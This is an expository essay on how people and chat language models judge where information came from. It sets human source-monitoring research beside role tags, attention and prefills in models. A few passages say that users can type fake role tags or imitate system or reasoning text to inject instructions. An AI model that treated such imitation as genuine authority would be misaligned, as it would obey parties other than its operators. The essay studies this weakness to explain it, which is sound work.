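# Tag-based and content-based source attribution in people and language models

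## Source attribution and how a chat model receives a conversation

Source attribution is judging where a piece of information came from. The source may be another person (who mentioned that the shop was closing?), a medium (was it in the paper or on the radio?) or oneself (did I say that aloud, or only think it?). Psychologists have studied source attribution for decades, mostly as a question about memory. It is now also a practical question for language models, because a company, a user, computer programs and the model itself all contribute to the single text a chat model works from, and the model should treat their contributions differently.

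One can attribute information to a source in two ways. Tag-based attribution means reading the source off an explicit marker attached to the information, such as the signature on a letter. Content-based attribution means inferring the source from features of the information itself, such as its style, its topic, its vividness or how easy it is to take in. For example, a reader might work out who wrote an unsigned letter from a closing phrase that only one relative uses.

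Both methods can fail. Signatures are easy to forge, and a forged one will fool a reader who checks nothing else. Phrasing misleads when two people write alike or when one imitates the other.

### Human memory in brief

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages. *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a Noba textbook chapter by McDermott and Roediger, defines encoding as the initial learning of information, storage as keeping it over time, and retrieval as accessing it when needed. An error can arise at any stage, and it is often hard to tell which one, because how a person encodes something affects both how it is stored and which cues will later bring it back.

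People also partly reconstruct what they remember, combining the traces they have with what they now believe must have happened. In a well-known laboratory task, participants hear fifteen words such as "door", "glass", "pane" and "curtain", and later try to pick those words out of a longer list. In the results that Noba reports, they recognised 72% of the words they had heard, but they also picked "window", which they had not heard, 84% of the time. One explanation is that the list made them think of "window" as they listened. If so, they remembered a real thought of their own but mistook it for a word they had heard. Psychologists call the processes of attributing memories to sources "source monitoring". On the leading account, people mostly infer a memory's source from what the memory is like.

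### Tokens, attention and training

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and a few special symbols that ordinary typing does not produce. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The text a model can use at one time is called its context window. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows this window, the system shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Users may not notice that parts of the conversation have been removed.

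A model can draw only on its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the tokens in its context window. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concludes that if a turn is deleted from the text, that exchange never happened for the model, and that rewriting one of the model's earlier answers changes its past.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers. Attention moves information between tokens. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the query of the token at position *i* with the key of each token *j*, and gives *j* a weight proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key. The weights add up to 1, and the token at position *i* receives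 the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In practice, each layer does this many times in parallel. A token can receive information directly from another token thousands of places back if its query matches that token's key.

The index *j* never exceeds *i*, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A marker must therefore come before a passage to affect how the model represents it. If a letter were signed at the end, a transformer would have computed its representations of the body before it reached the name. Tokens after the signature could combine the two, but the representations of the body would not change.

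Later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The software therefore stores them, and for each new token it computes only that token's vectors. These cached keys and values are the nearest thing a chat model has to a stored memory of the conversation. They do not fade, so the thousandth token has access to the same keys and values from the start of the text as the tenth did, although it may give them very little weight.

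Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token across a very large body of text. Its penalty, or loss, for each token is the token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a model that has also learned from examples of instructions and answers replies that it is Paris.

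Those examples belong to post-training, which covers everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example conversations, where developers normally count the loss only on the assistant's tokens. Training reduces the sum −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens), where *m*ₜ is 1 for a token in an assistant turn and 0 for any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the model's job is to answer, and training it to predict users' questions wastes training signal and can lead it to memorise prompts. Developers differ over which assistant turns to count. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the loss covered every assistant turn for one version of the model, but only the last turn and its reasoning for a version that reasons before it answers.

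The masked tokens still matter because the assistant's tokens draw on them through attention, but this objective never directly rewards a model for tracking who wrote what. The text in the assistant's turns during fine-tuning is also largely the work of other people or other models. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on post-training, describes the common recipe, in which developers collect good prompts, have a strong language model vary them, and have that model or another one write the answers. At this stage, the assistant's turn holds text that the model should learn to produce, regardless of who wrote it.

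### One conversation, seen twice

Suppose a user asks how many legs a lobster has, the assistant replies "Ten," and the user asks "Are you sure?" The screen shows these messages as three bubbles, with the user's on one side and the assistant's on the other. The company running the service has also instructed the model to answer briefly, but the user does not see this instruction.

The model receives all of it as one string. In the version below, "(open)" and "(close)" stand for the special tokens that begin and end a message:

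> (open) system (line break) Answer briefly. (close) (open) user (line break) How many legs does a lobster have? (close) (open) assistant (line break) Ten. (close) (open) user (line break) Are you sure? (close) (open) assistant (line break)

The string ends just after the opening of an assistant message, which cues the model to write one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide warns that without this cue, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Once cued, the model generates tokens until it produces the one that closes the message.

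To answer "Are you sure?" sensibly, the model has to treat "Ten." as its own earlier claim. The only explicit sign of that is the opening of the message, a few tokens before. Special tokens that mark a stretch of the input as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text are called role tags. A tag appears once, at the start of a message, and the words after it are not labeled individually. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lays out a prompt in the format of Meta's Llama 3 models token by token. A start-of-text symbol takes position 0, and the system header takes positions 1 to 3, with the ordinary word "system" between two special tokens. The instruction "Extract verbs from input" fills positions 4 to 7. Apart from their content, only their positions distinguish those four words from text a user might write. In a long message, a word may be thousands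 of tokens from its tag, and the model has to recover the role by attending back to the tag or infer it from the text.

The tags are also conventions that each model has to learn. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use entirely different special tokens for the same role. Even two models built on the same base can use different tags. Hugging Face compares Mistral-7B-Instruct, which marks the start and end of a user's message but has no opening tag for the assistant's words, with Zephyr-7B, whose tags name both speakers. Either model would do far worse with the other's tags.

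### What the roles convey

OpenAI defines a message's role as the field that "specifies the source of each message", and lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Many formats put developer messages in the system role. Models that reason before answering have a separate role for the reasoning. Ye and colleagues describe this role along with the others.

| Role | Where the text comes from | How the model should take it |
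|---|---|---|
| System | The company that made the model, or the developer of the application | Standing instructions and background, such as a persona or today's date; they outrank the user's |
| User | The person using the service | A request to carry out, unless it conflicts with higher instructions |
| Assistant | The model's own replies | A record of what it has already told the user |
| Reasoning | The model's working before a reply | Its own private thinking, to trust and act on |
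| Tool | A program, such as a web search or a calculator | Information about the outside world, with no power to give orders |

A role tag thus labels a text's source and comes with a rule about the text's authority. Ye and colleagues think designers have overloaded the tags, which now have to signal how far to trust a text, whether it might be hostile, what persona the model has adopted and how polished its writing should be.

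The tags identify a message's source less precisely than they appear to. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and also as a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model, so a document that no user wrote can arrive under the user's tag. The application, not the model, assigns the roles, and developers may send any sequence of messages, including assistant messages that the assistant never generated.

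A common case of this is the prefill, text placed in the assistant's turn by someone other than the model. A developer who wants an answer in a strict data format can write its first few characters, and the model will continue from there without an introduction. Hugging Face documents the same technique for reasoning, so a developer can also write the start of what will appear to be the model's private reasoning. A prefill carries the same assistant tag as on-policy text, which is text the model itself generated in the present context, so a model can only tell the two apart, if it can at all, by their content.

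### From typed prefixes to reserved tokens

Role tags grew out of prefixes that users typed by hand. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, someone who sent GPT-3 the question "What is 1+1?" might get back "What is 2+2?". To get an answer, people wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The pretraining data contained plenty of dialogue, so the likely continuation after "Assistant:" was a reply. These prefixes were ordinary text that anybody could type anywhere.

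When ChatGPT launched in 2022, software took over the labeling from the user. In March 2023 OpenAI opened the underlying model to developers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explains that earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while the new one took a sequence of messages with metadata. The model still received these messages as one sequence of tokens, in a format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). OpenAI later withdrew its description of the format, but *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) preserves a copy. In that description, OpenAI presented ChatML as a way to tell the model explicitly who wrote each passage, and hoped this would help solve the problem of users inserting instructions that appear to come from someone else.

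OpenAI also noted that if a developer builds the whole conversation as plain text, a user can type the characters of a tag and start a false message. Reserved tokens prevent this, provided the software keeps typed text separate from real tags. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user who types the reasoning tag into Claude may get only a few ordinary tokens that spell it. Even when users cannot produce the real tag, they can still imitate how a system message or a piece of reasoning sounds.

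Developers added further roles as they needed them. The tool role first held the results of simple function calls, and later became the way agents, models that act over many steps, receive information from the outside world. Developers gave reasoning its own role because searching messily for an answer and stating it cleanly make conflicting demands on training. OpenAI's 2025 Harmony format splits the assistant's output into separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final reply, as Lambert describes.

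### When tag and content disagree

In an ordinary conversation, the tag and the content indicate the same source, so a correct attribution doesn't show which cue the model relied on. To find out, researchers have to make the cues conflict, for instance by putting the assistant's phrasing under the user's tag, and see which one the model follows. It may not always follow the tag, since Wang and colleagues found that models they had trained to separate roles often relied on the type of task and on how close a passage was to the start of the text.

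It is also unclear whether a wrong attribution is a failure of memory. When someone insists on having heard "window", the fault could lie in encoding, storage or retrieval, or in a bad inference from an otherwise sound memory. When a chat model takes a user's sentence for its own, the sentence and its tag are still in the context window, with their keys and values intact, unless the system has cut that part of the conversation. If they are still there, the error must come from what the model computed from the tag, or from how little weight it gave the tag.

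## How people infer the source of a memory from its content

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term reality monitoring for how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. They proposed that people do this by judging the memory's characteristics. In the early 1990s Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the proposal into the source monitoring framework, which covers any sources a person might confuse, such as two speakers, a tabloid and a news magazine, or a dream and a waking event.

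In the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell write that a mental experience typically includes no single feature, tag or label that specifies what it is. Instead, people attribute it to a source by considering its features and their own beliefs about how memories from different sources differ. On this account, human source attribution is mostly content-based, and source labels, the supposed markers of origin stored with each memory, play little part. Someone can remember correctly that a shop was closing and still be wrong about who mentioned it, because judging who said it takes an extra step.

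### What memories from different sources are like

Perceptual detail is usually evidence that a memory came from the outside world, because people's memories of events they perceived tend to contain more colour, sound and texture than their memories of events they imagined. The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, an article on reality monitoring, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures might conclude that it came from the radio rather than television.

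Contextual detail, meaning where and when something happened, also suggests that a memory is of a real event. Memories of imagined events typically have less vivid information about time and place. If an idea comes to mind without a setting, a person may attribute it to general knowledge, inference or belief rather than to a remembered event.

People can use semantic detail, which is what the memory is about, to infer which source would be likely to supply such content. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who attribute a statement to a left-wing newspaper because the statement fits the newspaper's politics. They could do this without remembering anything about reading it.

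*The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* also lists a person's emotional response when the memory formed. Both real and imagined events can provoke emotion, so it doesn't consistently indicate either one. It helps when a feeling would accompany one possible source but not another. A person who remembers blushing after a tactless remark has some reason to think they said it aloud.

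Traces of mental effort in a memory suggest that the person generated its content. Psychologists call these traces cognitive operations, and they include records of searching for an answer, reasoning towards it or deliberately forming an image. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) predicted that images formed with considerable effort would be easier to distinguish from real events in memory. By the same reasoning, a thought that comes to mind without effort should be easy to mistake for something perceived. That may be why so many people who hear "door", "glass" and "pane" later insist that they heard "window".

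None of these cues is conclusive, because memories from one source vary and can resemble memories from another. Johnson and Mitchell point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. On average, people rate their false memories as having less perceptual detail than their true ones, though individual memories can differ from this pattern.

The framework is verbal, but Bayes' rule expresses its logic compactly. Let *f* stand for the features of a memory that might be of something heard or something imagined. Then

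P(heard | *f*) / P(imagined | *f*) = [P(*f* | heard) / P(*f* | imagined)] × [P(heard) / P(imagined)]

The ratio in the first brackets measures how well the features separate the two sources. It is large if such features are common among heard things and rare among imagined ones, and it is 1 if they are equally common in both. The ratio in the second brackets is what the person would have believed about the source before considering those features. People need not actually do this calculation, but it shows that someone who has forgotten nothing can still misjudge the source if the features are ambiguous or the prior expectation is mistaken.

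People make most judgements about a memory's source quickly and without deliberation. They sometimes check more slowly, particularly when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town.

### Words imagined in another person's voice

If people judge source from a memory's features, making an imagined word more like a heard one should make the two harder to tell apart. *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (Johnson, Foley and Leach, 1988) tested this prediction. In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates listened to a laboratory assistant say some words, such as "bird", and imagined other words, such as "tree". Some imagined saying the words themselves, some imagined the assistant saying them, and some imagined them in the voice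 of a different assistant, whom they had heard read a paragraph aloud.

After about three minutes of chat, the experimenter gave the participants a surprise memory test. They heard 30 old words and 30 new ones, and decided whether each word was one they had heard earlier, one they had imagined, or new.

| Voice in which participants imagined words | Correct source, among old words they recognised | Imagined words they thought they had heard |
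|---|---|---|
| Their own | 89% | 12% |
| A different assistant's | 78% | 17% |
| The speaker's | 62% | 44% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in the middle column, so people who had imagined the speaker's voice did not do much better than chance. The groups did not differ significantly in telling old words from new ones, with scores between 77% and 84%, so the voice mainly affected how well people judged where the words came from.

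The different assistant's voice controlled for the amount of sensory detail participants imagined. Imagining anyone else's voice might take more detail than imagining one's own, and that alone could make imagined words seem heard. But participants who imagined the different assistant should have produced as much detail as those who imagined the speaker, and they made significantly fewer errors. The specific resemblance between the imagined voice and the real one therefore mattered. The evidence that the amount of detail matters is weaker here, since the difference in errors between imagining one's own voice and the different assistant's was only marginally significant.

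The errors also went mostly in one direction. Imagining words in the speaker's voice led participants to attribute imagined words to the speaker. But they rarely thought they had imagined a word they had heard (7% to 12% of heard words), and the voice they imagined made little difference to this.

The first experiment was small, with seven to nine people in each group. In the second, another 15 people listened to a recording of a woman called Carol saying words, imagined words in Carol's voice, and imagined words in their own. They correctly distinguished heard words from imagined ones 75% of the time when they had imagined their own voice, and 64% of the time when they had imagined Carol's. They attributed to Carol 35% of the words they had imagined her saying, compared with 18% of the words they had imagined saying themselves.

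Johnson and colleagues took these results as evidence against source labels. If people relied on a stored label for "imagined", they would make errors when the label was lost, but the number of errors should not depend on which voice they had imagined.

### Attributing statements to the expected speaker

People can remember the voice that said something, but they also infer who said it from what they know about the possible sources, such as that doctors talk about medicine more often than lawyers do. Arnold, Bayen and colleagues studied this in *Hierarchical modeling of contingency-based source monitoring* (2012), using doctor and lawyer statements that Bayen and other colleagues had used in 2000.

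Their 48 participants saw two faces, named Ralf and Uwe, each shown with a series of statements. One man was a doctor and the other a lawyer. Some statements were typical of a doctor and some of a lawyer, but each man made equal numbers of both, so his profession did not predict which statements he had made. Half the participants learned the professions before they saw the statements, and the other half learned them only when the test began. At the test, everyone judged whether Ralf, Uwe or neither had made each statement.

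The table gives percentages calculated from the response counts. They leave out the statements that participants took to be new.

| Who had made the statement | Response | Professions known from the start | Professions revealed at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected speaker | Correct speaker | 71% | 82% |
| The unexpected speaker | Correct speaker | 58% | 33% |
| Neither | Expected speaker | 60% | 74% |

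Participants who learned the professions late did well when the doctor had made a statement typical of a doctor, but when the lawyer had made it, they were right only a third of the time, which is worse than chance. The bottom row shows that this bias came from their expectations about who would say what. Neither man had made those statements, so participants who attributed one to either man had no source to remember, yet they chose the expected speaker about three times in four.

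Arnold and colleagues think that people who can't remember a source match their guesses to how often they believe each source produces that kind of item. After the test, they asked participants how many of the typical statements each man had made. The expected speaker had made 50% of them, but the average estimate was 57% among participants who had known the professions throughout and 61% among those who learned them late. People who gave higher estimates also guessed the expected speaker more often, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55 in the two groups. The researchers had expected people who knew the professions from the start to notice the even split and guess without bias, but as a group they still leaned towards the expected speaker.

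### Separating memory from guessing

Suppose someone recognises a set of statements and remembers the source of 40% of them. They guess the source of the other 60%, choosing the expected speaker 80% of the time. They will correctly attribute 88% of the statements that the expected speaker made (40% from memory, plus 80% of the remaining 60%, or 48%, from guessing). They will correctly attribute only 52% of the statements that the unexpected speaker made (40% from memory, plus 20% of the remaining 60%, or 12%, from guessing).

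The person remembers the same amount in both cases, so the 36-percentage-point difference comes entirely from guessing. Someone who tested only expected pairings might conclude that the person's memory for sources was excellent.

Write *d* for the probability of remembering the source of a recognised item, and *g* for the probability of guessing the expected speaker otherwise. Then

- correct on expected pairings = *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*
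- correct on unexpected pairings = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *g*)

Adding the two lines gives 1 + *d*, so a researcher who has only the scores can calculate *d*: 0.88 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.40. This is a simplified form of the model that Arnold and colleagues fitted. Their model has two more parameters, the probability of detecting that an item is old or new and the probability of guessing that an undetected item is old. It also assumes that people remember both speakers equally well.

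Applying the same arithmetic to the doctor and lawyer experiment suggests that participants who learned the professions late remembered the source of only about 15% of the statements they called old, and guessed the expected speaker about 79% of the time for the rest. Those who knew the professions from the start remembered the source of about 29% and guessed the expected speaker about 60% of the time for the rest, by the same estimate. The guessing rates are close to the 74% and 60% in the bottom row of the table, which come from different items. This is some evidence that the model describes what participants were doing.

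Among the participants who learned the professions late, those with poorer source memory made more biased guesses (a correlation of −0.62). Someone who remembers few of the pairings has little chance to notice that the doctor and the lawyer each said many kinds of things, and so guesses from the stereotype.

### Fluency mistaken for fame

A memory can affect people's judgement even when they recall no details. People process something more easily if they have encountered it before, and psychologists call this ease fluency (its nearest counterpart in a language model is low surprisal). An easily processed name feels familiar, but people can't tell from the feeling alone where they know the name from. It may belong to a celebrity, or they may have read it on a list a few minutes ago.

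Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, used this ambiguity. They had 40 students read aloud a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf and Valerie Marsh. Half the students gave the names their full attention, while the rest also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. The experimenters then told everyone that no name on the list was famous, and asked them to pick out the famous names from a mixture of listed names, new nonfamous names, and moderately famous names such as Christopher Wren and Minnie Pearl.

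A student who recognised a name from the list could therefore be certain that it was not famous. Students who had read the list with full attention used this knowledge, calling 19% of the listed names famous, compared with 31% of the new unknown names. Students who had divided their attention called 27% of the listed names famous but only 17% of the new unknown ones. Reading a name such as "Sebastian Weisdorf" had made it more familiar to these students, but they could not say why.

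A separate recognition test confirmed that divided attention had damaged students' memory of the list: they recognised 30% of the listed names they were tested on, against 63% for students with full attention. Jacoby and colleagues then estimated how often students called a name famous when they failed to recognise it. Having read the name earlier raised that rate from 31% to 51% with full attention, and from 19% to 39% with divided attention. The increase was 20 percentage points in both groups, so distraction seems to have left the names just as familiar but removed the students' means of explaining why.

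Distraction during the test had a similar effect. When students read the list normally but listened for odd numbers while judging fame, they called 28% of the listed names and 14% of the new unknown names famous, compared with 13% and 18% without the distraction. The distracted students had presumably stored as much about the list as the others, but did not have enough attention free to retrieve it. However, the experimenters excluded 11 people, more than a third of those tested with the distraction, for missing too many of the digit runs, so the comparison rests on a selected group. The excluded people's fame judgements resembled those of students with full attention, perhaps because they could not stop checking whether they had read each name before.

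These students attributed familiarity to the wrong cause, but nobody asked them where they had met a name. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) reviews experiments that asked people about source directly. In one, people saw some words and heard others. Later, they tried to identify words flashed briefly on a screen and said whether they had seen each one, heard it or not met it before. They were more likely to answer "seen" for words they managed to identify, whether they had seen them, heard them or neither. In another, researchers made words on a screen easier to read by flashing each one just beforehand, too briefly for people to notice. This also raised the number of "seen" answers, but not "heard" answers. People apparently took ease of reading as a sign that they had read the word before, so fluency can bias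 a source attribution.

Huang and Shanks also tested whether fluency is associated with correct source attributions. In their first experiment, 48 students studied words in large or small type, in the upper or lower part of a screen. At the test, each word emerged gradually from behind a row of hash symbols, and students pressed a key as soon as they could identify it. If they thought the word was old, they then rated how sure they were of its original size and position. Students identified words faster when they went on to get both details right than when they got neither right. Thirty students showed this pattern and fifteen showed the opposite. Students were not reliably faster when they got both details right than when they got only one right.

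The test words were all in medium type in the middle of the screen, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used ease of reading to judge whether a word had been large or small, high or low. A student who paid close attention to a word while studying it might later identify it faster and also remember its position, without either causing the other. Huang and Shanks acknowledge that their first experiment does not exclude such a common cause. So the evidence that fluency can mislead people about a source is stronger than the evidence that it helps them identify the right one.

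### When inference succeeds and when it must fail

Inference from content usually works because the cues are usually right. Most things that people remember in rich detail did happen, and most medical advice does come from medical people. The guessing example can show how much this is worth. If the expected speaker makes a share *p* of the statements, then

overall accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*)[*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

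With the earlier values of 0.4 for *d* and 0.8 for *g*, a person is right 81% of the time when the expected speaker makes 80% of the statements. Someone who remembered just as much but guessed between the speakers at random would be right 70% of the time. Expectation therefore adds 11 percentage points without any improvement in memory. (Always guessing the expected speaker would do better still, at 88%, so matching guesses to frequencies is a good policy but not the best one.)

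If each speaker makes half the statements, as in the doctor and lawyer experiment, the biased guesser also scores 70%, because losses on unexpected pairings cancel the gains on expected ones. If the expected speaker makes only 20% of the statements, the biased guesser's score falls to 59%, so knowing about doctors and lawyers lowers accuracy. A psychologist who deliberately pairs lawyers with medical statements makes a normally useful habit produce errors. Such experiments can show that people rely on expectation, but their error rates are weak evidence of how often people go wrong in ordinary life.

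Even when people's expectations are usually right, relying on them leads to errors in the exceptions. People whose guesses are more biased toward the expected speaker attribute that speaker's statements more accurately and other statements less accurately, so they will tend not to credit a lawyer who gives sound medical advice.

Inference also fails when different sources leave similar memories. Johnson and Mitchell describe people who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and who later often remembered hearing that he broke it. Anyone who understands the original sentence is likely to think of the pitcher breaking, and the thought comes too easily to leave much trace of effort. People can also misjudge one memory because of what they remember about another. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found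 that people were more likely to claim that they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen, and that these errors increased with the number of seen objects it resembled.

More careful thought helps only if there is more to retrieve. The person who doubts the memory of Frank at the party can look for evidence of where Frank was that evening, and the student who half-remembers Sebastian Weisdorf can try to recall the list. But if someone had imagined Carol's voice perfectly and without effort, in the same room and at the same time as Carol was speaking other words, nothing in the memory of an imagined word would distinguish it from a heard one, however clearly they remembered it.

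## Whether people also store source labels

Someone who had imagined Carol's voice perfectly could still tell the imagined words from the heard ones if they had stored a note with each, such as "I only imagined that one". Johnson and Mitchell say only that memories don't typically include such notes. Other theorists have argued that people do store source labels, and that human reasoning would go badly wrong without them.

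### List markers

In a common memory experiment, people study several lists of words and later say which words were on a particular list. They knew the word "dog" long before the experiment, so finding it familiar doesn't tell them whether it was on the second list. In 1972 the psychologists John Anderson and Gordon Bower proposed that studying a word creates a new element in memory, called a list marker, which records that one occurrence, so a word that appears on two lists gets two markers.

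Anderson and Bower (1974), in *A propositional theory of recognition memory*, describe the information a marker might lead to. Someone who studies "dog" may store the facts that the letters were red, that they thought of a dog chasing a cat, and that their stomach was gurgling. They may also store the proposition "In the context of List N, I studied dog", which is effectively a source label. Retrieving that proposition would explain why some participants say they "just know" a word was on the list.

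Some of these links never form, and people fail to retrieve others. A person without the direct record might still remember that their stomach gurgled while they studied "dog". If they also know that it gurgled all through List N, they can infer with high confidence, but not certainty, that "dog" was on that list. If they remember only the gurgling, they will be much less sure. The theory therefore allows for both tag-based and content-based attribution, and it treats the label as a remembered fact that can be missing like any other.

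People may also store a label but fail to reach it. Anderson and Bower attach markers to concepts rather than words, partly because of a 1970 experiment by Light and Carter-Sobell. People studied ambiguous words with an adjective, as in "strawberry jam" or "traffic jam". They were much more likely to recognise "jam" later if the adjective at the test suggested the same meaning. On this theory, someone who studied "traffic jam" and then sees "strawberry jam" arrives at the wrong concept and finds no marker there.

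### Holding a claim without believing it

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, arrive at the idea of source labels, which they call source tags, by asking what human intelligence would have needed in order to evolve. They begin with a simple mind that treats everything it has stored as true. Such a mind needs no marker meaning "true", because storing information already amounts to accepting it. But it can't safely learn from others, who may be lying or mistaken. If a liar tells a hunter with such a mind that there is more game across the river, the hunter will combine this with what he already knows, draw conclusions and act on them. Cosmides and Tooby compare the result to a wrong entry in a running total, which makes every later total wrong.

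The remedy is to store the claim with its source, as "he says that there is more game across the river". The hunter can then reason about the claim, and even act on it, without mixing it freely with what he takes to be fact. A child who watches her mother pretend that a banana is a telephone can store the pretence as her mother's, so she doesn't become confused about what bananas are. People can also nest one source inside another, as when a translator argues that Homer says that Odysseus told Achilles something.

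This is a good argument because stored labels can do something that later inference can't. Someone who works out where a claim came from only when they recall it may already have drawn conclusions from it, and may no longer know which ones. Stored labels also let people who learn that an acquaintance is unreliable doubt everything they have stored under that person's name. Cosmides and Tooby accept that this often isn't possible, because people keep their conclusions but lose the grounds for them.

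Labels take resources to maintain, so Cosmides and Tooby expect people to lose them once a claim is well established or comes from someone they trust. For example, hardly anyone remembers who told them that apples are edible. Evidence that people forget sources therefore can't easily refute the theory. But the theory does imply that labels should last longest on doubtful claims, where they are most useful.

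For direct evidence, Cosmides and Tooby cite an experiment by Gerrig and Prentice (1991). People read a story containing statements such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious", and later judged whether statements were true in the real world. They judged statements that conflicted with general knowledge faster than those that agreed with it, and faster still when the context suggested that the questions would come from the story. Cosmides and Tooby take this as a sign that people had stored the conflicting statements separately, perhaps with a tag pointing to the story. But people might also judge a statement about contagious mental illness quickly because it is so odd. The functional argument is stronger than this evidence, but it mainly shows that people must keep doubtful claims apart while they reason about them, not that the labels last for weeks.

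### Telling a label from a very good clue

A label and a clear memory of Carol's voice are both stored information that indicates a source. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a label is just a feature that is very common for one source and very rare for the others. Tag-based and content-based attribution differ in substance only if labels behave differently from features such as voice, topic or vividness.

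One difference should be that labels resist similarity between sources, which is why Johnson, Foley and Leach counted their results with imagined voices as evidence against labels. A short calculation gives an idea of how much room those results leave. Suppose people read a correct label for a share *d* of the words they recognise, and get half of the rest right by guessing. Those who had imagined the speaker's voice were right 62% of the time, so

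*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.62, which gives *d* = 0.24

By this estimate, people used labels to identify the source of at most about a quarter of the words, and fewer if other features helped. In the second experiment, where people were 64% correct, the estimate is 0.28. For people who imagined their own voice, it is 0.78. Anyone who thinks people relied only on labels would have to explain why imagining a different voice removed more than two-thirds of the labels. They could reply that people sometimes stored the wrong label because the imagined word seemed so much like a heard one. But then people would be choosing the label from the word's features, so they would still be inferring the source, at encoding instead of at retrieval.

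Labels should also work equally well whatever the content, so a stored note that the lawyer made a statement should be as useful for a medical statement as for a legal one. Raw scores mix memory with guessing, but researchers can separate the two with the kind of model that Arnold and colleagues fitted, which *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* also describes. A difference in the memory estimates between expected and unexpected pairings would not rule out labels, because people might pay more attention to a lawyer who talks about medicine and so be more likely to store a label for what he said.

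### Is source retrieval all-or-none?

Psychologists have focused mostly on another possible difference between labels and features. Someone who looks for a label should either find it or find nothing, but features can favour a source to varying degrees.

Suppose people have heard words in voice A or voice B, and now rate how sure they are that each word was in voice A. A researcher can count only the surest ratings as "A" answers, then gradually include less sure ones. At each cut-off, let *H* be the share of A words that count as "A" answers, and *F* the share of B words that do. If people remember the source with probability *d* and otherwise guess "A" with probability *g*, then

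- *H* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*
- *F* = (1 − *d*)*g*

*H* − *F* equals *d* whatever *g* is, so a graph of *H* against *F* is a straight line. If evidence is graded, the graph should curve. For example, suppose the evidence for A words and B words forms two bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. With a cut-off midway between the means, *H* exceeds *F* by 38 percentage points. With a cut-off so strict that only 5% of B words pass, the gap is 21 points.

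In 1999 Andrew Yonelinas reported curved graphs when people judged whether they had studied a word before, but straight ones when they judged its source. He concluded that people either retrieve a source completely or not at all. Slotnick and Dodson challenged this in 2005 by reanalysing the same data. Yonelinas had pooled words that people recognised confidently with words they barely recognised, and people could only guess the source of words they failed to recognise. Among the most confidently recognised words, the source graphs were curved.

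Other experiments also favoured graded retrieval. *Graded expression of source memory revealed by analysis of gaze direction* describes one in which people heard words in a male or female voice, then saw them in print and rated the voice on a seven-point scale from "very sure female" to "very sure male". A graded model fitted their ratings. According to *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner*, most researchers thought recollection was all-or-none until about 2006, when evidence of this kind began to accumulate. But Klauer and Kellen showed in 2010 that all-or-none memory can also produce curved graphs if people who remember a source don't always choose the end of the scale. The graph's shape was therefore not enough to settle the dispute.

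Harlow and Donaldson (2013), in *Source accuracy data reveal the thresholded nature of human episodic memory*, measured how accurate people were instead of how confident they felt. Participants saw a point on a circle paired with a word. Later they saw the word and tried to mark the same point. If memory is graded, weaker memories should produce answers spread more widely around the right place. If retrieval either works or fails, some answers should cluster near the right place and the rest should fall evenly around the circle. Harlow and Donaldson found the second pattern and concluded that retrieval "sometimes simply fails". After a longer delay, more of the answers were evenly scattered. Participants didn't know how long the delay would be when they studied a pair, so they can't have studied the long-delay pairs less carefully.

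In a later version of the task, 19 people each studied 720 words and also rated whether they recognised them. The scatter remained when only recognised words were counted, so unrecognised words can't explain all of it. Models in which retrieval can fail completely best fit the accuracy and response times of 14 participants, and the other five located words at or near chance. A separate analysis found that some, but not all, of the apparent guesses were the locations of other words, especially words studied at nearby times and places.

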